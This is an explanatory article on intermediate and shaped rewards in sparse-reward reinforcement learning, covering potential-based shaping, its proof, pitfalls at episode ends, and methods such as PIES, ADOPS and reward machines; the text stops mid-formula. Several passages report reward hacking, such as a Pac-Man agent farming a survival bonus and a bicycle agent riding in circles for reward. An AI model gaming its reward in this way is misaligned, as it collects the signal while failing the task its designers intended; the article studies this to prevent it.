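# Intermediate rewards from prior knowledge in sparse-reward, long-horizon reinforcement learning

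## Why sparse rewards stall learning and what an intermediate reward adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, without being shown the correct actions. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a reward. Training then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. This works well when informative rewards arrive often, but many useful tasks give a reward only on completion, such as when a robot has assembled a part or a program passes its tests. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is sparse, and a task in which many decisions precede the outcome has a long horizon. Together they can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. One remedy is an intermediate reward, which is given for progress before the task ends. Designing one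 usually takes some prior knowledge of how the task proceeds.

### States, policies and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the agent in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be probabilistic. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds only about 0.35. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy.

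The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it is a tuple M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that T depends on the present state and action alone, whatever came before. The return from time t is

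Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

For a given policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

Many experiments in this field use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. PPO plays a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates, for each action, how much better or worse the outcome was than the value function predicted. It then raises the probability of the actions that did better than predicted and lowers that of the others. It also limits each update to discourage large changes to the policy, which reduces the harm from one lucky batch.

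### The DoorKey task

DoorKey, a small puzzle in the MiniGrid library of grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning, illustrates the problem. A wall splits the grid into two rooms, and the agent has to find a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square on the other side. Grids range from 5×5 to 16×16. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions, five of which have an effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle (which opens the door). The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), so an agent that uses half its steps gets 0.55, and failure earns 0.

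DoorKey looks trivial to a person but is hard for an untrained agent that acts at random. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that the pick-up action has an effect only in the few states where the agent faces the key, and the opening action works only in the one state where the agent holds the key and faces the door. Memorising a sequence of moves does not help in the 8×8 version described in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), because the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal all change between episodes. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) still includes the task among its tests.

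### Finding a success and crediting it

Sparse rewards cause two separate difficulties, exploration and credit assignment, and it is easy to blame one for the other's failures.

Exploration is the search for experience worth learning from, here a first success. With infrequent feedback, as Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the chance of stumbling on a rewarding sequence of actions is low, and the usual trick of mixing in some random actions searches too inefficiently. Until a success turns up, learning has nothing to work on. A common learning rule, temporal-difference learning, adjusts Q(s, a) in proportion to an error:

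δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If every value estimate starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, then the temporal-difference error δ is zero at every step and the estimates don't change. PPO stalls similarly, because no action has turned out better than any other.

When the agent reaches the green square after, say, sixty actions, the training procedure must work out which of them mattered, a problem called credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods rely on recency, giving an action more credit the closer it is to the reward. In DoorKey, this favours the last few steps across the second room over picking up the key, which made those steps possible. The key's value also depends on what the agent does next, because the key is useless if the policy never opens the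 door. With the one-step rule above, the first success changes only the estimate for the final move, and later visits carry the information back one step at a time.

Pignatelli and colleagues use a key-and-door task like this to separate exploration from credit assignment. Exploration has to supply successful episodes. If the agent has collected enough of them and its policy still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. How many are enough was still an open question when they wrote, but they cite evidence that standard algorithms, including PPO, often learn little from a few isolated successes, and that replaying those successes more often helps a good deal.

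Recent work still starts from the same two problems. *SpikeCredit* (2026) describes sparse rewards as an obstacle to exploration and a reason that information must travel across long stretches of time. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) extends standard simulated robot tasks to ten times their usual horizon to make both problems worse. Sparse rewards also affect agents built on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose, plans and code. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single reward at the end gives these agents a sparser and noisier signal per step as the horizon grows.

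### What checkpoints save

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers four actions of which exactly one is right, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. Random play then succeeds once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. If the learner instead receives a reward after every second correct step, random play finds the right pair of actions about once in 4 × 4 = 16 attempts. A learner that keeps each correct pair and replays the pairs it has found at the start of every later attempt needs an average of 5 × 16 = 80 attempts to find all five.

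The placing of the checkpoints matters a great deal, because the longest gap dominates the sum:

| Steps that bring a reward | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 only | 1,048,576 |
| 8 and 10 | 65,552 |
| 5 and 10 | 2,048 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 80 |
| Every step | 40 |

The calculation favors intermediate rewards in several ways. Real algorithms need many repetitions to learn a pair of moves because each success changes the action probabilities only slightly, whereas the calculation assumes that one success is enough. It also assumes that the same actions work every time, which is false in DoorKey, where the layout changes. Finally, it makes random play look worse than it often is, since an agent in a grid world can usually undo a wrong turn and can reach the goal by many routes.

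Above all, the checkpoints have to be correct. Suppose one of the five rewards goes to a wrong pair of moves. The learner picks up that pair just as quickly, in about 16 attempts. From then on every attempt contains the error, so the learner never succeeds, whereas random play would have succeeded once in a million attempts.

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) proved a related result about the longest gap. They studied value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the states next to it, using rules of the environment that are known in advance. Their theorem covers tasks without randomness in which the agent must pass all the checkpoints in a fixed order and can pass each only once per episode. With a reward only at the goal, the number of updates needed to find a successful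 policy equals the distance from start to goal. Adding rewards at the checkpoints reduces it to the longest distance between consecutive checkpoints, counting the start and goal, which is a drop from 8 to 3 in their illustration. For the ten-step task above, it would fall from 10 to 2. The reduction in the table is far larger, a factor of 13,000, because the table counts attempts, which are almost entirely due to exploration, whereas the theorem counts only the updates needed to carry value back from the rewards.

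One experiment used a 9×9 MiniGrid maze with three routes to the goal, each blocked by a series of locked doors. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and in the version with intermediate rewards, collecting a key or opening a door gave 2. After 40 training episodes, 90 of 100 learners with the intermediate rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 episodes, 74 of the learners without them did. The intermediate rewards therefore sped up learning considerably, but in a maze this small most learners could eventually reach the goal without them.

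They also tested a misleading extra reward. In a small Pac-Man game with rewards for winning and for each food pellet, the agent won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. Adding a reward for every step it survived cut that to 12.9%, because the agent focused on dodging the ghost and left food uneaten. Collecting the given reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Pellets are true checkpoints because Pac-Man can eat each one only once and must eat them all to win, but the agent can collect the survival reward at every step without getting closer to winning.

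### Adding, replacing and redistributing reward

The designer usually keeps the task reward R and adds a shaping reward F to it. The agent trains on R + F, in the altered process M′ = ⟨S, A, T, R + F, γ⟩, but R alone measures how good the finished policy is. The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals. He fed a pigeon for turning slightly towards a spot, then only for moving nearer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak.

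*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) includes a DoorKey version of F called "DenseDoorKey", which adds rewards for subgoals to make up for the sparse reward at the goal. Suppose such a version gave 0.2 for taking the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door. An agent that did both and then wandered until time ran out would collect 0.6 in training but score zero on R.

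Evaluating policies by R matters because adding F can change which policy is best. In another maze, Zhai and colleagues found that with a goal reward of 10, their learners settled on a 24-step route past extra keys and doors, although a 12-step route existed. When the goal reward was raised to 1,000, the learners switched to the 12-step route. Some forms of F provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance, but an arbitrary bonus has no such guarantee.

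Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping from two similar techniques. Reward replacement trains the agent on a substitute for R, such as a model's score of how closely the current image matches the phrase "the agent is on the green square". The agent then has no true reward to correct a bad substitute, and a guarantee about R + F does not carry over unless someone proves a link between the substitute and R. Reward redistribution keeps each episode's total reward but moves it to different steps. If a successful DoorKey episode had a total reward of 0.9, the training procedure might afterwards assign 0.3 each to taking the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. This helps with credit assignment but much less with exploration, because a failed episode has no reward to redistribute.

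### Sources of knowledge, and bonuses that need none

In principle a reward only has to specify the task, but *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) notes that in practice designers add hints about how to do it, and proves that suitable hints reduce the experience an agent needs. These hints can come from many sources. A person may supply a heuristic, such as the number of squares between the agent and the key. A plan can supply subgoals, such as reaching the key, then the door, then the goal. A language model can write the reward function as code from a description of the task, or judge from a text account whether a move was sensible. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can compare two screenshots and pick the one closer to the goal. Developers can also train a progress model on recordings of the task to estimate how much of it is complete.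 These sources differ in cost and in how often they are wrong, and any of them can reward the wrong intermediate state.

Novelty bonuses require no knowledge of the task. They are also added to the reward during training, giving R + β × bonus, where β sets the bonus's weight. A count-based bonus gives 1/√N for entering a state for the Nth time: 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, and 0.1 on the hundredth. A curiosity bonus is larger the worse the agent's own model predicted the result of its action. Either can get an agent to explore beyond the area where it started. But in DoorKey, the count-based bonus is the same for an unvisited patch of floor as for the first sight of an open door, so the agent has to explore many irrelevant new states along with the relevant ones.

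Kayal and colleagues compared four such bonuses on MiniGrid tasks. Counting visits led to the best exploration when the agent received the grid as a compact encoding. It did much worse with colour images, mostly because it relied on a learned summary of each image to decide which states were the same. A bonus for keeping the policy's choices random was less affected by the switch to images, though it was not always the best. Rewarding the agent for learning varied skills did not improve exploration.

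## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, says that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it received reward while heading towards the goal and no penalty while heading away.

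The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal by as much as it is rewarded for moving toward it. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to balance these rewards and penalties when the agent discounts later rewards, and proved that adding such a shaping reward does not change which policies are best.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is then

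F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers any fixed potential: a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. A foolish potential preserves the best policy just as well as a clever one.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

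[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears twice with the same discount, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potentials are bounded. The agent starts at s₀ before making any choice, so this amount is the same for every policy.

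Klassen also derives the result from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal action values:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

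The two potentials after R make up F. So Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and since that equation has only one solution when γ is below 1,

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for the values of any policy. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum in the shaped task therefore also falls 0.05 short in the original task. This is useful because training usually ends with a good policy rather than a perfect one.

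### A key that the agent can drop

Suppose a version of DoorKey takes three moves: picking up the key, opening the door and stepping onto the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent can also drop the key and pick it up again. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key in hand, 0.6 with the door open and 0 at the goal.

| Move | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Shaping reward |
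|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 | 0.27 |
| Open the door | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Step onto the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 | −0.60 |
| Drop the key | 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 | −0.30 |

On the direct route, the discounted shaping rewards sum to 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.81 × (−0.6) = 0, so the return is 0.81, the discounted value of the goal, with or without shaping. After discounting, the negative shaping reward on the last move cancels the two earlier positive ones, but the agent still receives a total reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on that move.

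Replacing the potentials with a plain bonus of 0.3 for every key pickup and 0.3 for opening the door changes the best policy. Finishing directly earns 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.38. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key earns 0.3 on every second move, for a total of 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.3/0.19 = 1.58, so the best policy never opens the door. Even going round the loop once before finishing raises the return to 1.42. With the potentials, a pickup followed by a drop earns 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0, however often the agent repeats them.

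When the agent holds the key, opening the door is worth 0.9 on the task reward alone, and dropping the key is worth 0.729. Shaping lowers both values by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.429, so the gap is still 0.171, as the identity implies.

The discount factor in F is easy to forget. If the designer omits it and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward, picking up the key adds 0.3 and dropping it subtracts 0.3. The subtraction comes one step later and is discounted to 0.27, so each round of the loop gives a net gain of 0.03.

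### In what sense the form is necessary

Papers often describe the potential form as "necessary and sufficient" for policy invariance, which sounds as if every other shaping reward were harmful. The claim is narrower. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, add the condition in a footnote: necessary if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics of the task. For any F that is not of the potential form, someone can construct transition probabilities and a task reward for which F changes the best policy. (Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is also harmless, and the theorem allows for it.)

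Many other rewards may be safe for a particular task. If the agent in the example could not drop the key, the plain bonus would do no harm, because the agent could collect it only once and would lose by delaying. But the designer would have to know that the key cannot be dropped. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. With the potential form, the shaping terms reduce to a constant whatever the transition probabilities are. With other forms that depend on both the old state and the new one, the designer would have to fit F to the specific probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of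 a given task.

### Where the episode ends

Most training runs in episodes, where the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not go to zero. It depends on the final state, and so on the agent's actions. Grześ gives a small example with two goals. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first goal yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless goal for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

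The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. This is counterintuitive because the goal looks like the most promising state. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but shows in the 2017 paper why this fails. In the key example, it would cancel the deduction of 0.6, and the agent would keep 0.27 + 0.216 = 0.486, the discounted potential of the last state before the goal. If the states before two goals had different potentials, this leftover reward would again bias the agent's choice between them.

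The rule also covers episodes that run out of time. Suppose the designer makes the potentials ten times larger, 3 for the key and 6 for the open door, and stops each episode after ten steps. If the final state keeps its potential, an agent that opens the door and waits beside it until time runs out collects 0.9¹⁰ × 6 = 2.09, more than the 0.81 it would earn by walking to the goal. Setting the final potential to zero gives the waiting agent an added reward of −6 on its last step, which brings its total to 0. The same state can keep its usual potential whenever an episode continues past it.

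This mistake is common because time limits are often set by the training software rather than the task, and a designer who thinks only about goals and failures can overlook them.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential that comes from a model still in training, for instance one that learns from a vision-language model's judgements, changes as the agent learns. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case. The shaping reward becomes

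F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where the subscript marks the version of the potential in force at that time. The sum still telescopes, provided that the number added on arrival in a state is the number subtracted on departure. Suppose the agent picks up the key when that state's potential is 0.3, and a retrained model raises it to 0.5 before the next move. If the software then subtracts 0.5, the two terms no longer cancel: 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 leaves a penalty of 0.18 for having picked up the key. Algorithms that store past moves and recompute their rewards later can break the pairing in the same way.

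According to Bahrpeyma, if the potential depends only on time, the guarantee applies to the original task with a clock added, but if it depends on the learner's own value estimates or current policy, the guarantee covers only an enlarged problem whose state includes those quantities. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has shown that the enlarged problem has the stable rules that standard learning theory requires.

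### Potentials over actions

Advice often concerns actions ("with the key in hand, open the door"), and a potential over states expresses it badly. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan allowed the potential to depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing their values. In the key example, opening the door is worth 0.9 and dropping the key 0.729. Suppose the advice gives opening a potential of 0.3 and dropping a potential of 0, which correctly ranks opening higher. The shaped values converge to 0.6 and 0.729, so an agent that picks the larger one drops the key. Adding Φ back restores the values to 0.9 and 0.729.

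### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Even then, an adviser has to express advice as potentials, which is awkward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets the potential of that action to 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action earns no extra reward. In 2015 they proposed a method that takes any reward for good behaviour, Rᵃ, and finds a potential whose shaping reward matches it.

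Alongside its usual values, the agent learns a second value function Φ, using −Rᵃ as the reward. Once learning has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −Rᵃ(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranged, this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = Rᵃ(s, a)

so the shaping reward matches the advice. They tested the method on a 20×20 grid with a reward only in the far corner, where the advice paid 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes, because it discovered that it could move back and forth for reward, like the bicycle. The agent with the converted advice learned faster than one without any.

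*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the claim of policy invariance was nevertheless wrong. For an agent in state s at time t, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the agent only needs to add back the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), and therefore nothing if Φ starts at zero. But Φ has moved away from zero by time t, so adding back Φ₀ does not cancel the remaining shaping rewards.

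Φ learns from negated advice, so −Φ approaches the total discounted advice the agent can expect. The shaped value therefore approaches the task value plus the value of all future advice, which is what the agent would have learned if the advice had been added as a plain bonus. One might have suspected this from the method's aim, because a shaping reward that equals the advice on average at every step will do harm if the advice is harmful.

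Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the finding that good advice speeds up learning. They also tested misleading advice, which the original experiments had not, and found that the agent could settle on an inferior policy. Adding back the current Φₜ restored the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

Their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), drops the potential form and gradually removes the advice. The agent biases its choice of actions towards the advice with a weight ζ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 500, the weight is 0.8 after 100 episodes and 0 after 500. From then on only the task reward counts, so misleading advice slows learning but does not determine the final policy, as long as enough training remains to recover. If C is too small, the advice fades before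 the agent has found the task reward and helps little.

### Correcting only the bonuses that change a choice

Novelty bonuses have a similar problem, because they depend on the agent's whole history and are not potential differences. One family of conversions gives the agent its bonuses and subtracts them later, on the last step of the episode at the latest. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted must grow with the delay. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 500 steps requires a penalty of about 15.

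Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested such conversions, along with PIES, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents depend on novelty bonuses to find them. None did better than the unconverted bonus. Their alternative, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which action the agent prefers. The agent keeps separate estimates of the expected value from the task reward and from the bonuses. If an action is worse than the best one for the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus until its combined value is just below that of the best action. If an action is among the best for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus when the bonus is too small to keep it among the best.

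In the key example, dropping the key is 0.171 worse than opening the door. If there are no other bonuses, a novelty bonus of 0.1 for dropping the key doesn't change the preferred action, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 0.3 would change the preferred action, so ADOPS reduces it to slightly under 0.171.

ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Forbes and colleagues also prove that in any non-trivial environment some safe shaping rewards are not potential differences, because their total may depend on the agent's actions. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem because these rewards use the particular task's values. The agent has to estimate those values, and its early estimates are poor. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee also assumes that the training algorithm eventually settles on stable policies.

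### A head start and nothing more

These results do not imply that shaping speeds up learning. For example, a potential with the same value everywhere preserves the best policy but gives the agent no guidance.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that updates each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. One agent receives potential-based shaping, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every action in state s. Given the same experience, both make identical updates. On the first key pickup in the example, the shaped agent starts from estimates of 0 and computes an error of 0.27 from the shaping reward. The other agent computes the same error from its initial estimates, 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27.

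The two agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on differences between action values, as with the common rule of taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally. If the agent stores its values in a table, the designer can therefore set the table's initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. Setting the initial value of every state is difficult with a neural network, which is one reason to keep shaping. The equivalence also explains why a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once.

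An ideal potential Φ(s) is the value of s under an optimal policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that with this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the key example, the potentials are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Each of the three correct moves then earns a total reward of 0, while dropping the key earns −0.171 right away, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. But knowing these values requires having already solved the task, so in practice the aim is to approximate them.

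A potential can also speed up credit assignment without helping exploration. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects with the mountain car, a weak car that must first back away from the goal to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. During learning it moved entirely at random, so shaping had no influence on what it experienced. Each step cost 1, and the figures are average returns over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes:

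| Potential | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −784.7 | −185.1 |
| Higher towards the right, where the goal is | −378.5 | −290.3 |
| Higher with altitude | −594.2 | −182.3 |

Rewarding progress to the right helped most at the start, but later left the car about 105 steps slower than with no shaping. In theory, every version eventually reaches the same policy, but 100 episodes were not enough to overcome the misleading reward.

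### Scale and offset

Multiplying a potential by ten or adding a constant to it preserves the order of the states. It also preserves the optimal policies, provided the potential is kept at zero at the end of each episode. But *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that either change can determine whether the agent learns in reasonable time. If all action-value estimates start at Q₀, the first update in a state raises an estimate only when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The shaped reward should therefore exceed this threshold for helpful moves but not for unhelpful ones.

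Even with the ideal potential, which is the optimal value function, learning can fail if the agent's initial estimates are too high or too low. On a 25×25 grid with this potential, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When estimates started at 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all. When they started at −1, the first action the agent tried looked better than the untried ones, so it kept repeating that action. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to stabilise.

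The scale of the potentials matters most at the goal. When the agent enters the goal, it receives the goal reward minus the potential of the previous state, so with estimates starting at 0 and a goal reward of 1, potentials should lie between 0 and 1. If the open door had a potential of 6, the agent would receive 1 − 6 = −5 the first time it reached the goal, and training would make the move that got it there less likely.

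The offset compensates for mismatched initial estimates and for rewards that arrive on every step. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward for every move between such states by b. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step. Suppose each step in the key example gives a reward of −1 and estimates start at 0. Picking up the key then gives −1 + 0.27 = −0.73, so the agent lowers its estimate of that move even though the move was right. The formula gives b = 1 and an offset of −10, which raises the reward for the pickup to 0.27.

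The correction causes a problem at the end of the episode, where the potential must stay at zero. Stepping from the open door onto the goal now earns −1 + 9.4 = 8.4, but ending the episode anywhere else brings a similar bonus. Early in training, the agent may therefore head for whichever ending it finds first. The method suits long episodes better than short ones, and it is less suitable when the task is mainly about reaching one ending rather than another.

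When a potential varies smoothly, as a distance does, small changes can earn a reward of the wrong sign, and adding a constant to the potential doesn't fix this. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.60 to 0.65 earns 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.60 = −0.015, so the agent receives a penalty for a small improvement. With negative potentials, small retreats can earn a positive reward instead.

### When shaping provably saves experience

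Policy invariance can make shaping useless for one class of algorithm. R-max, for example, builds a model of the environment, treats every state it has not sampled enough as extremely valuable, and plans the best route on that basis. Grześ points out that shaping cannot change the planned route if these unexplored states have a potential of zero, just as it cannot change the best policy of the task. This holds however good the potential is over familiar states. To guide R-max, the designer has to give unexplored states non-negative potentials, with higher values for the more promising ones, so that the agent visits those first.

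There are few general proofs that shaping speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 analysis by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong, who measured the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping keeps that number small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. In 2022, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano proved that suitable shaped rewards reduce the experience needed by agents that explore by seeking novelty. Their proof depends on building those rewards into the exploration method and on particular choices of shaping, so it does not extend to an arbitrary potential used with PPO.

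## Rewards from plans, subgoals and distance estimates

The invariance theorem holds for any potential, so it does not help a designer choose a good one. Designers often know the order in which events must happen, such as getting a key, opening a door and reaching the goal, or roughly how far each state is from the goal. To use this knowledge in a potential, they must turn it into a number for every state the agent may enter.

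### Counting the steps of a plan

In 2008 Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko proposed plan-based reward shaping, in which the potential is the number of the plan step the agent has reached. The designer describes the task through facts, such as "the agent holds the key", and abstract actions, each with its preconditions and effects. A planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. For DoorKey, the plan is to take the key, open the door and go to the goal square. If each of the first two steps adds 0.3, the potentials are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, as in the earlier example.

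The plan omits the turns and forward moves between these events, which makes it easy to find but leaves the potential constant between plan steps. At γ = 0.9, every move the agent makes while carrying the key gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03, whether it walks towards the door or away from it.

People can also supply subgoals, even if they could not operate the robot themselves. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from volunteers. They warn against using a potential that is high only at the subgoal and zero elsewhere. If that potential were 0.3, the agent would earn 0.27 on reaching the subgoal and lose 0.3 on its next move. Their own potential grows with the number of subgoals reached so far, so it does not drop when the agent moves on. In a four-room grid, a pinball game and a robot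 picking task, agents learned faster with this method than with no shaping, random subgoals or the subgoal-only potential.

### Remembering which subgoals are done

A count of past subgoals depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Okudo and Yamada prove that the shaping rewards still telescope, so they lower the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(h), where h is the list of states visited so far. But this amount can differ between histories, and an agent that cannot tell two histories apart keeps a single value estimate for both.

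*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) trained DoorKey agents on images that do not show whether the agent holds the key. Suppose such an agent has the key on half of its visits to the locked door. Toggling the door with the key earns the shaping reward of 0.24 from the earlier example, and toggling without it earns 0. The image is the same in both cases, so the agent learns an average reward of 0.12 for toggling and toggles whenever it sees the door. If it arrives without the key, it keeps toggling until time runs out. It should turn round and look for the key, but a policy that depends only on the image cannot act differently in the two cases.

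Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, supply the missing memory. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward. One for DoorKey, in the version where the agent can drop the key, could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent picks up the key | Key held |
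| Key held | Agent drops the key | No key |
| Key held | Door opens | Door open |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | Finished |

The agent receives the machine state along with the image, so it can learn to search in "no key" and to toggle in "key held". The designer can also attach a potential to each machine state. All of this depends on detecting events correctly. If the detector registers the key as held when the agent has only seen it, the machine advances too early and gives a false positive reward.

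A complete description of the DoorKey grid would include whether the agent holds the key, so the machine would add no information. Other tasks need the machine's memory even when the agent sees everything. For example, if the agent had to ring a bell before opening the door, and the bell left no trace, the current observation could not show whether it had rung.

### A guess of the value and a shorter horizon

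A distance estimate can rank every state, including those between two subgoals. Planning programs often compute one by solving a simplified version of the problem, such as one without walls. Ignoring walls would be misleading in DoorKey, because a square beside the dividing wall can be close to the goal in a straight line but many moves away.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a guess h(s) of the optimal value function. They add it to the reward and at the same time reduce how far ahead the agent looks:

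reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

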